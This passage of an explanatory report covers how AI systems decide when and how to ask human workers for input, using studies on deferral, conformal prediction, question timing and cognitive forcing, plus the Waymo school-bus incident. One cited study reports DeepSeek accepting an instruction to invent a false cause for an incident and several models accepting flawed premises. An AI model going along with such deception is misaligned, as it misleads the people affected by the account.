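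| Method | Photographs the model kept | Accuracy on those | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained together | 51.7% | 99.2% | 96.3% |
| Trained separately | 79.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% |

Training the two together gave better accuracy than the person alone, while training them separately only matched it. These figures don't account for the burden of asking the person. Per 100 photographs, joint training sent about 28 more to the person and prevented about 1.2 more errors, or roughly 23 extra questions for each extra error prevented. If errors are weighted as they were at the counter, 23 questions would be worth asking to prevent a wrong acceptance, which is as bad as 50 questions, but not to prevent a wrong refusal, which is as bad as 10.

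Deferral can also change who suffers from the errors. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag compared how often tweets in African-American English and in other English were wrongly flagged as hateful or offensive. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone, 3 points for a simulated moderator alone, and 45 points when the two were combined by comparing confidence. Checking the software and the staff separately could miss this bias, so an office has to check the combined decisions.

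Later research addresses conditions that the early papers held fixed. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary over time, as they do on a rota. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method that handles missing records of experts' decisions and controls how much work each expert receives. An office using learning to defer would need both features, since it rarely has every clerk's decision on every case and can't send all the difficult visitors to its best clerk.

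### Conformal prediction: keeping a list of options

Conformal prediction needs only past cases with known answers, not the record of the person's decisions that learning to defer requires. It turns a model's scores into a short list of options that contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses. A system can then ask for help whenever the list has more than one entry.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a planner for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. In their example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works as follows:

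1. A language model suggests four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among the letters, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
3. Before the robot goes into use, people mark the right option in 400 example scenarios. For each scenario, the software subtracts the right option's score from 1. A high result means that the model thought the right option unlikely.
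4. The software sorts the 400 results from low to high. For a target of 85% it takes the 341st, because 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341.
5. In a new scenario, the software subtracts that result from 1 to get a cut-off and keeps every option that scores at least as much.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the 341st result is 0.70, which makes the cut-off 0.30. If the plastic bowl scores 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay on the list and the robot asks. If they score 0.75 and 0.15, it uses the plastic bowl without asking. The right option scored at least 0.30 in 341 of the 400 examples, so it should pass the cut-off in at least 85% of new scenarios of the same kind. (Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter setting, to be 99% sure that their particular 400 examples had not given a lucky result.)

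The scores don't have to be accurate for this to work. When the researchers replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, KnowNo still reached its target by asking for help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%.

In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, compared with 62% when the robot never asked. A simpler way of building the list did equally well but asked in 81% of scenarios, compared with 67% for KnowNo. In a longer task, sorting toy food by a person's tastes, KnowNo asked at least once in 92% of trials.

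Conformal prediction leads to this many questions because it fixes the success rate and has the system ask as often as needed to reach it. If the model's scores are accurate, the list of options is as short as possible on average, but the method doesn't account for the person's time. *CoFineLLM* (2025) therefore trains the language model to produce shorter lists, and reports substantially fewer requests for help from the same kind of planner.

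The method also treats all mistakes alike. If the permit office had the same cut-off of 0.30, the list for the visitor at 85% would contain only "match", since "no match" scores 0.15. The system would accept him without asking, at an expected cost of 15, when a question would have reduced it to 5.2. The office could set a stricter target, but it would need the costs of the two errors to decide how strict.

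### Asking about part of a case

In the approaches described so far, the system either settles the whole case or hands it all to the worker. A worker is often more useful on a single point. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a case a system should send to a human after roughly assessing all of them.

They found that the value of asking a worker about part of a case is how much the worker's view of it matters to the outcome, multiplied by how much of that view the AI's own assessment fails to predict. At the counter, a passport's expiry date matters a great deal, but the software reads it reliably, so asking the clerk adds almost nothing. The software may be unable to predict whether she likes the photograph, but her opinion of it doesn't affect the decision. Her view of whether a second document looks genuine could both matter to the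 decision and be hard for the software to predict.

A large gap between the AI's scores and the worker's is not in itself a reason to ask the worker a question. If the AI scores every case two points too high but ranks the cases correctly, the designer can subtract two points from each score instead of having the AI ask.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2019 and 2021. They divided the reviewing of a paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and had language models score each one. They then tried to predict the average score that reviewers had given the paper on a scale of 1 to 10. These are the average errors with GPT-5-mini as the AI:

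| Information used | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| The overall score that GPT-5-mini gave when asked for one | 1.87 |
| GPT-5-mini's scores on the ten aspects, corrected using past papers | about 0.70 |
| Reviewers' views on all ten aspects | 0.481 |
| GPT-5-mini's scores plus reviewers' views on three aspects | 0.475 |

With the other two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, asking about three aspects came within 0.004 and 0.013 points of the full human review. When the system could ask about two or three aspects, choosing them at random was 0.08 to 0.17 points worse. Choosing those on which the AI and the human seemed likely to disagree most was about as bad as choosing at random.

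The rule picked the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality and significance. A fixed checklist of those three did just as well. So the experiment supports asking people about a few well-chosen points, but gives no evidence that a system needs to choose them separately for each case. A permit office might get most of the benefit by studying its past cases once and writing two or three standard questions.

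In this study, a language model extracted the "human views" from reviews that people had already written, so no reviewer actually answered a question. The same reviews also supplied the scores to predict. When the researchers took the views from one reviewer and the scores from the others, the three aspects still recovered 89% to 94% of the improvement from all ten, compared with 94% to 98% when both came from the same reviews. The researchers say the results are probably optimistic and make no claim about hours saved, since a reviewer has to read the whole paper anyway. Similarly, asking a clerk fewer questions may save little time if she has to open the file before she can answer any of them.

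The rule also never selected the ethics aspect. Fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned ethics, so asking about it could hardly improve the predictions. Tan and colleagues recommend that institutions keep a protected list of such matters, which a human always assesses. In their data, this added one question per paper and made almost no difference to accuracy. At a counter, signs that someone is forcing the visitor to apply might belong on such a list.

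### Early and late questions

An answer is worth less once the system has acted on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) puts the value of an answer at a given moment at no more than its value at the start multiplied by the share of the work so far that does not depend on the missing information. If 60% of an agent's steps so far rest on a guess about the goal, learning the true goal can bring at most 40% of the original benefit.

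To measure the effect, the researchers took 84 tasks with missing information and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of steps, without letting the agents ask for it. For comparison, they also ran each task with full instructions and with no clarification, for a total of more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the share of tasks that an agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

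| Tasks | What was missing | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | The goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Using software tools | Which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Repairing code | The goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Repairing code | A rule or limit | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
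| Repairing code | Which data to use | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In the tool tasks, knowing the goal had lost nearly all its value by 30% of the way through the task. These tasks take only 6 to 20 steps, so an answer 10% of the way through arrives at the first or second step. Information about the data lost its value more gradually, perhaps because the agents could find some of it by exploring.

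The paper's table doesn't support its abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. This happened clearly only with missing data in the tool tasks, where agents scored 25% when told at the 90% point and 33% when never told. In the code repairs, even the latest answers in the table were better than none. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points mean little. A third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, was so hard that agents mostly failed even with full instructions, and timing made no clear difference.

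In 300 further sessions on those company tasks, the researchers let agents decide whether and when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer versions of all three models have since been released. If the pattern in the tool tasks is typical, questions about the goal came too late to help much.

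A system should ask early about whatever the rest of the work depends on, and leave details until they come up. Agents in HiL-Bench could see few of the gaps until they had begun work, and an early question may be unnecessary because the answer is on the next page of the file. At the counter, the system should establish which permit the visitor wants before it checks anything else. It can ask for a missing date of entry when it reaches that part of the form, provided the visitor is still there.

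Gulati and colleagues provided clarifications with no penalty for asking, but a worker needs time and attention to answer. A dispatcher may be in the middle of another call when her answer would be most useful. The rule can account for this by setting a higher penalty for questions at bad moments, and the system can then compare asking now with asking in a minute.

### When the numbers are wrong

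Each of these methods assumes that some number is accurate. The expected-loss rule needs calibrated probabilities, which means that about 85% of the visitors whom the system scores at 85% are rightful holders. Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems they usually aren't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each kind of answer.

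Overconfidence does the most harm where the system doesn't ask. Suppose it gives each visitor in a group a 97% chance of being the rightful holder and accepts them all, but only 90% are. Accepting them costs 10 each, while asking would have cost 4.8. Nobody at the counter notices, because the system never asks about these cases.

The system's probabilities don't have to be exact, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of a threshold a probability falls. For the visitor the system scored at 85%, asking the worker is right whether his true probability is 60% or 95%. Accuracy matters most near the thresholds of 43% and 96%, so an office with limited time for testing should check the scores there.

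The clerk's error rate is harder to establish. If she makes 5 mistakes in 50 cases with known answers, her true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 21%. This uncertainty doesn't change the decision to ask about the visitor at 85%, because asking is worthwhile unless she is wrong more than about 41% of the time. Measuring her on the wrong cases is a bigger danger. The system asks only about difficult visitors, and her error rate over all visitors will understate her error rate on those. And if she worked alone when the office tested her, the result won't show how often she goes along with a score on the screen.

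She may also make one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose she accepts 30% of impostors but refuses only 5% of rightful holders. If there is an 85% chance that a visitor is the rightful holder, she is wrong less than 9% of the time, compared with the 10% assumed earlier. But the expected cost of asking her rises from 5.2 to 7.35 because she accepts more impostors, which is the costlier error. An office should therefore record the two kinds of error separately. KnowNo assumes that the person it asks always chooses correctly, so its 85% target no longer holds if that person sometimes picks the metal bowl.

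Finally, each method assumes that future cases will resemble those it learned from. A new camera or a redesigned passport can make that assumption false overnight, and the guarantee of conformal prediction then no longer holds. Even when nothing changes, the guarantee holds only on average. A system could meet an 85% target and still be wrong about every visitor with a very old photograph, as long as there were few of them.

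Some recent work tests this directly. *CoFineLLM* reports that its method held up well in trials with real robots, on tasks and in surroundings unlike those used to train and calibrate it. Tan and colleagues fitted their rule to papers from 2019 and tested it on papers from 2021. It was still close to the best, though with two of the three models it would have asked about significance before originality. A two-year gap at one conference is a smaller change than a new type of document.

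Tan and colleagues also recommend sending a random share of cases for full human review, whatever the system's scores. At the counter, the clerk would sometimes check a visitor whom the system would have accepted at 99%. The expected-loss rule doesn't justify these checks, because the expected benefit for each visitor is smaller than the effort of checking. But the checks provide evidence about cases in which the system is confident and wrong, which it can't collect if it asks the clerk only when it is unsure.

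## How to put the question and how far to trust the answer

Even when a system asks about the right case and reaches a worker who can see the answer, the decision can still go wrong if she misreads the question or the system trusts her reply too much. In January 2026, an exchange between a driverless car and its remote assistant went wrong in Austin, Texas, and federal investigators have published both the question and the answer.

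### The school bus in Austin

Waymo's cars and their remote assistants communicate mainly through questions and answers. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that comes to an unusual row of cones at roadworks and might ask which lane they close. The assistant can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and view a 3D picture of what the car has detected. She can then mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. The car keeps assessing the road while it waits and after she answers.

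The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of a bus, were extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

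A Waymo car with nobody in it, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other vehicles passed the bus before the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same, but nobody crashed.

The car had behaved correctly until it received help. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants give advice "which the system can decide to use or reject", but that ability made no difference here. The car may have checked the "No" against its own cameras and accepted it, or it may have had no effective check. The NTSB has not said how confident the software was, what the assistant could see, or why the assistant answered "No".

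A Waymo letter to Congress, quoted in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, adds that a car may ask a remote assistant "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed", as a safety redundancy. This works when the assistant stops a car that was about to make a mistake, but it adds a new risk if the assistant's mistake can also set a correctly stopped car moving.

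The NTSB's account, published on 3 March 2026, is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the investigation would likely take 12 to 14 months. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects it to take 12 to 24 months and notes that the agency's recommendations are not binding.

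A month before the incident, Waymo had recalled its software over a different fault that also made cars pass school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, the software could classify a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car out of the way. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. The recall concerned the software's own decisions, not remote assistance, so there is no reason to expect the update to stop a car from acting on a wrong answer from remote assistance.

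Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that more incidents followed, including one on 25 March that the NTSB added to its investigation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The inquiry, which is not a finding that the update failed, will examine what caused the later incidents and could show whether other wrong answers from assistants played a part.

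### The parts of a question

The question in Austin covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could mean that it was another kind of bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the assistant's view was too poor to see any signals. A car could reasonably drive on in the first two cases but not in the third, and the word "No" alone doesn't distinguish between them. There is no evidence yet that the wording caused the wrong answer, but a designer could easily remove the ambiguity.

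A designer has to decide more than the wording of the question. The table shows what a complete question might look like at the residence permit counter.

| Part of the question | At the counter | What may happen if it is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| What the system wants to know | "Is the visitor the person in this passport photograph?" | The clerk judges the quality of the photograph instead |
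| The evidence and its age | The passport photograph, nine years old, beside a camera image taken 40 seconds ago | She judges a picture of the previous visitor |
| The possible answers | "Same person", "Different person", "Cannot tell" | She guesses |
| The system's own leaning | Hidden until she has answered | She repeats it, and her answer adds nothing |
| The time allowed | "Two minutes, then the case goes to desk 4" | She rushes, or the visitor waits indefinitely |
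| What each answer will cause | "'Same person' issues the permit now" | She gives a casual answer to a serious question |

The age of the evidence matters most where things change quickly. A picture of a passport is still good after ten minutes, but a picture of a bus may be wrong after five seconds. A still image can also catch flashing lights between flashes. A short, timestamped clip would avoid that, and so would a live view if the worker watched for long enough.

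A "cannot tell" button keeps guesses out of the decision only if pressing it changes what happens next. If the same question just comes back, workers will learn to guess. At the counter, the system could respond by asking for a second document. On the road, the car could stay where it is and send a new clip from another camera.

Stating the consequences can also distort an answer. If a clerk reads that pressing "Different person" will send the man in front of her away without a permit, she may hesitate to press it even when she is fairly sure. The designer has to decide whether the worker is there to report what she sees or to make the decision. If she is only reporting, the designer can ask about the evidence in neutral terms, as long as the system doesn't treat her report as permission to act.

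### Yes or no, a list, or an open question

A yes-or-no question takes the least time to answer and leaves the software almost nothing to interpret. It suits a worker who only has to confirm a simple fact, such as whether a gate is open. But the worker can only accept or reject the system's description of the case, so if that description is wrong, both answers may mislead.

Multiple choice lets the system separate the possibilities. In Austin, the choices could have been "school bus, signals on", "school bus, signals off", "not a school bus" and "cannot tell". These take longer to read than "yes" and "no". Because the system writes the list, the right answer may also be missing, so the robot planner KnowNo always adds "an option not listed here".

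An open question, such as "What is happening in front of the car?", lets the worker report something the software's designers didn't anticipate, for example that a child has dropped a bag under the bus. But typing or speaking takes time, and the software has to interpret the answer, which can create new ambiguity. "It's fine now" might mean that the child is safe or that the car may go. A reasonable compromise for urgent work is a short list of answers with room to add a few words, and an open question only if nothing on the list fits.

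Sample answers can steer people too. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, had language models write clarifying questions about invented business decisions. In one, a company must decide how to launch an AI companion, and the launch depends on a forthcoming "AI Safety Summit". The model asked what the summit's outcome would be and offered two examples, strict regulations or favourable guidelines.

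The experts could answer the question because the scenario was fictional, but nobody at a real company could know the answer. The revised task then said that "intelligence confirms" strict limits on addictive design. In a real office, a manager could answer with a guess, and the revised task could then present that guess as confirmed. The question should have included "not known yet" as an option, or asked what the company wanted to do under each outcome.

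### Read-back

People who exchange urgent instructions by radio or telephone can guard against misunderstanding with read-back, in which the receiver repeats the message and the sender confirms or corrects it. When a controller tells a pilot to descend to 6,000 feet, the pilot repeats "6,000" and the controller listens for a mistake. Hospital laboratories use the same method when they telephone a ward with an urgent test result.

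Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) studied phone calls in which hospital laboratory staff asked the person receiving a result to repeat it. They found errors in 29 of 822 calls, or 3.5%. Without the repetition, a ward might have acted on the wrong number or recorded it for the wrong patient.

Read-back fails if the sender doesn't correct mistakes in it. At Tenerife in 1977, the co-pilot of a KLM airliner read back the route the controller had given him and added that the plane was "now at take-off". The controller had not cleared it to take off and apparently thought it was waiting in position. He answered "OK" and then told the crew to stand by. The crew heard the "OK", which sounded like permission, but another radio transmission obscured the rest. The airliner hit another plane on the runway, and 583 people died.

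Because the system receives the worker's answer, it should read back what it understood and what it will do. In the Austin case, the car could have shown "You see a school bus with its signals off. The car will now pass it." The assistant could then have noticed that she had meant something else, or looked at the stop arms again. Repeating only the word she pressed is of little use, because "You answered: No" would have shown her nothing to correct.

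A confirmation message can catch a slip of the finger or a misread question, but not an honest mistake about the evidence, because a person who believes the signals are off will confirm that. It also takes time, and if it appears after every answer, people soon confirm without reading. Designers should therefore use it only for answers that permit something dangerous or hard to reverse.

### How much a "No" is worth

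Once the system has interpreted the answer, it has to determine how much weight to give it. Bayes' rule shows how to combine this evidence with the information the system already had. The numbers in this example are invented, not Waymo's.

Suppose a car is 90% sure that a bus has its signals on. It asks an assistant who makes a mistake 5% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. Over 1,000 stops like this one, the answers would come out as follows:

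| | Assistant says "Yes, on" | Assistant says "No, off" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals on | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Signals off | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The assistant says "No" 140 times, and in 45 of those the signals are on. So after a "No", the chance that they are on is 45/140, or 32%. As a formula:

P(on | "No") = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.32

A "No" from an assistant who is right 95% of the time leaves so much doubt because buses with their signals off are rare in this group of stops. Her few mistakes about the 900 buses with signals on make up a large part of all her "No" answers. If the car had started out only 50% sure that the signals were on, the same "No" would have left a 5% chance that they were.

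As with the clerk, the error rate has to come from similar cases. If the assistant is wrong 30% of the time when the sun shines into the camera, her "No" lowers the car's estimate only from 90% to 79%.

Her mistakes must also be independent of the car's. If low sun has hidden the flashing lights from the car's software, it may also hide them from a person watching the same video. Her answer would then partly repeat the car's uncertainty, and multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would overstate the certainty of the result. She helps most when she can see something the software has not used, such as video from another camera or from just before the bus stopped.

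The rule also needs a reliable starting probability. If the car's stated confidence is 90% but it is right only 60% of the time in such cases, a "No" from the worker leaves about a 7% chance that the signals are on, and the calculation above makes the car too cautious. A system that treats every answer as an order doesn't need this calculation, but it assumes that the worker never makes a mistake.

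### Why permission needs more support

A 68% chance that the signals are off is a poor reason to drive on, just as a 32% chance would be. A car that waits needlessly loses some time, but one that passes a loading bus may hit a child.

Suppose the company assigns a penalty of 1 to a needless wait and 200 to passing a bus with its signals on. The car should then go only if the chance that the signals are on is below 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. After one "No", that chance is still 32%, so passing has an expected penalty of 64, compared with 0.7 for waiting. Even if the assistant were wrong only once in 500 answers, her "No" alone would not justify going, because it would still leave a 1.8% chance that the signals are on.

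If the car should wait whether the assistant says "Yes" or "No", a single answer can't change the decision, so by the expected-loss rule the question isn't worth asking. The car would do better to keep watching the stop arms, or to ask only if it has a plan for getting more evidence after a "No".

One such plan is to require a second person's agreement before the car moves. If both assistants are wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the two policies compare like this over 1,000 stops:

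| Policy | Passes a bus with its signals on | Waits although the signals are off | Second questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go after one "No" | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Go only after two "No" answers | 2 | 10 | 140 |

The second assistant prevents about 43 illegal passes and causes about 5 extra waits. If each second answer takes 20 seconds, the 140 extra questions add 47 minutes of delay, or about a minute for each illegal pass prevented. That delay seems worthwhile near a school bus. But the remaining 2 illegal passes make up 2.4% of all passes, above the 0.5% limit, so even two people's answers would not be enough under these weights. If both assistants watch the same poor video, they may also make the same mistakes, and the second question may prevent hardly any illegal passes.

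The car can act on "Yes, the signals are on" at once, because that answer only keeps it where it is. At the counter, the clerk's doubts could likewise be enough to hold an application open, but her "Same person" would not override the issuing country's report that the passport was stolen.

Waiting has its own risks. A stopped car can block an ambulance, and drivers behind it may pull out to get round. Waymo had good reason to build its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, but the recalled software put that aim ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. In other work, doing nothing is the dangerous choice. A dispatcher's "no ambulance needed" should require more support than her "send one", even though sending one is the more active step. The designer has to ask which mistake does more harm rather than assume that stopping is always safe.

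### When the worker's answer contains a mistake

A worker can also give an answer that makes no sense, and a system that weighs only her general reliability may fail to detect this. Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested whether answers improved a model's advice and what models did when their instructions contained a false premise.

They wrote 30 business decisions and planted three ambiguities in each, drawn from four kinds. Four language models then tried to name the three kinds present. The models were right 83% to 96% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because picking three of the four kinds at random would score 75%. Three management researchers answered the questions asked by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model. Gemini then recommended a decision for each task with all, one or none of the ambiguities left in.

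Another model scored the recommendations from 1 to 5. When every ambiguity was resolved, the average score for keeping to the task's constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53. The average score for ease of carrying out the plan hardly changed, so a manager could not tell from a plan's practicality whether it was based on answers or guesses. The scores are rough, as sixteen managers who rated ten of the recommendations gave them an average of 4.58, compared with the model's 3.53, although the managers and the model broadly agreed on which were better.

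The researchers then took three of the clarified tasks and put a false or improper premise into each.

| Premise | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 Chat | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Broad market adoption" of a global product means 100 users in the first month | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
| Half the customers must switch from bottles to tubes, and bottle sales must not fall | Noted the problem, then complied | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
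| Staff must invent a cause for an incident to meet a customer's deadline | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

The researchers used one task for each kind of flaw, so their results cannot show how often any model goes along with a bad premise. Developers have since released newer versions of all four models. The middle premise is also less clear-cut than the researchers suggest when they call it mathematically impossible, because the company could keep up bottle sales by finding new customers.

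Still, the results point to a risk for frontline work. Three of the four models refused to help with a lie, but three also accepted the target of 100 users, which looks like a typing error. A busy worker is much more likely to leave out some zeros than to order a deception. A system that has just asked for a number may be especially likely to accept whatever the worker enters, because it supplies the missing information.

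The system should therefore compare an answer with the rest of the case before using it, and point out any conflict. For example, if a nurse enters a child's weight as 180 kilograms, the software can reply that the record from the last visit shows 18 and ask which is right. Read-back would only repeat "180" and leave the nurse to spot the mistake.

A system that disputed too many answers would defeat the purpose of asking. A clerk may recognise a visitor whose photograph scored badly, and her knowledge is valuable because it contradicts the score. The system should object when her answer conflicts with a specific fact, such as a date or a recorded weight, and not merely when it differs from the system's prediction.

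### Keeping an answer for later cases

If a worker has to answer the same question every morning, the system should probably remember her answer. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a way to do this for a team of eight engineers who keep an online data service running. Whoever is on duty uses the team's runbook, a set of documents on how to diagnose and repair known faults.

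When an alarm or a customer opens a ticket, an AI agent looks up the runbook, searches the service's logs, and posts suggestions for the engineer. Half of its first comments appeared within 36 seconds. The engineer's solution can also supply information that the agent had not requested. After she solves the problem, a second process compares the agent's suggestions with what she did, treats any difference as a possible gap in the runbook, and proposes an edit. A person reviews the edit before it goes in, and the agent can use the new text on the next ticket.

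Over 17 weeks and 232 tickets, the runbook grew from about 61,000 words to 82,000. Whether it helped is less clear. D'Antonio and Xie report that the team resolved tickets faster, and this holds for the later weeks of the first phase. In the second phase, though, the weekly average resolution time for alarms ranged from less than one day to almost nine, with no steady fall. There was no comparison group, and the number of edits did not clearly follow the number of tickets. The engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it.

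The reviewers caught at least one error that would otherwise have become part of the instructions. The agent had proposed a step telling engineers to check a log file that this service did not have. It had carried the step over from another service's runbook.

A wrong stored answer affects every case that reuses it. Suppose a clerk is wrong 5% of the time and the same question comes up in 100 cases. If the system asks her each time, it will get about five wrong answers. If it asks once and reuses her answer, there is a 95% chance that all 100 cases will be right and a 5% chance that all 100 will be wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but scattered errors contradict the other answers and may attract attention, whereas a repeated error looks like a consistent policy. A second person's check is therefore worth far more before the system stores an answer than before it uses one once.

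How long an answer stays valid depends on what it is about. "The signals are off" holds for a few seconds at one bus stop, and "the road is closed until Friday" holds until Friday. "We don't accept a picture of a passport" is a ruling, which should last until someone with authority changes it. The system needs to store each answer with the question, the evidence, the date and the name of the person who answered, so that a later worker can see what it covers and whether it has expired. D'Antonio and Xie did not build a way to find outdated entries, and they warn that a runbook may fill with stale advice over the years.

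They also advise against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback directly, because it may treat its mistakes as evidence and adopt bad solutions. A wrong suggestion that no engineer confirmed could reappear on the next ticket as if it were established practice. Keeping suggestions separate from confirmed answers prevents this, as long as "confirmed" means that somebody checked the answer, not just that nobody objected.

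## Which forms of conversation help people judge a system's recommendation

A worker may approve a system's recommendation because she has checked it or because nothing prompted her to object. The records show agreement in both cases. If she approves it without checking, her knowledge of the case doesn't affect the decision. Designers have tried to prevent this by changing what she sees and does before she answers.

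At the residence permit counter, the system now rates a match as more likely than not for the visitor with the nine-year-old photograph, and the clerk has to judge whether that rating is right. The conversation between them could take five forms.

| Form | What the clerk sees | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with explanation | "Same person, 85%. The eyes and ears match." | Accept or reject it |
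| Own judgement first | The two images, then the system's view once she has answered | Commit to an answer, then keep or change it |
| Explanation framed as a question | "The jaw looks different. What could account for that?" | Draw the conclusion herself |
| Evidence for and against each option | Points for and against "same person" and "different person", with no recommendation | Weigh them |
| Free conversation | A recommendation and a box for typing questions | Decide what to ask and when to stop |

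A designer can combine them, for example by letting the clerk talk to the system after she has given her own answer.

### Recommendation with explanation

An explanation is supposed to reveal faulty reasoning so that people can reject the advice based on it, but this works only if people check the explanation. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that explanations alone do not stop people from following wrong advice. Something has to force people to engage with the explanation, or they must gain from doing so, or checking it must be easier than doing the task themselves. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of AI support for pilots, notes that explanations can produce blind trust even in experts.

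How easy an explanation is to check depends on what it refers to. If the system rejects a passport because it expired on 3 June, the clerk can look at the date. If the system accepts a face because the eyes match, she has to compare the faces herself, which was already her task.

### Own judgement first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step, such as a checklist or a pause, that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong about 3 of every 12 meals, each time because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

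Two designs showed the advice and an explanation at once, and one of these also showed a percentage when the AI was unsure. Three others used cognitive forcing. One required participants to click a button to see the advice, another had them answer first and then reconsider, and the third made them wait 30 seconds. The sixth design had no AI. Each participant worked with two designs.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
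|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but on meals where the advice was wrong, they still did much worse than people who got no advice. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that they also rejected some good advice. The averages imply that people got about 72% of the remaining meals right when they saw the advice immediately, and about 67% with cognitive forcing.

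The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a simple delay. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and preferred least. The benefit also varied with how much a person enjoys hard thinking. Among those who enjoy it more, the share who followed wrong advice fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance.

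What the system does after the person answers matters too. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested a system that waited for a person's answer and then explained why its own was better. People followed its wrong advice about as often as those who got an ordinary explanation without answering first. The researchers suggest that an argument aimed at a person's own choice is more persuasive. If a permit office asks a clerk for her view and then has the software rebut it, the office could therefore lose the benefit of asking.

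### Explanations framed as questions

In the questions discussed so far, the system asks a worker for something it lacks. It can also ask about a point it has already assessed, so that the worker reasons it through herself.

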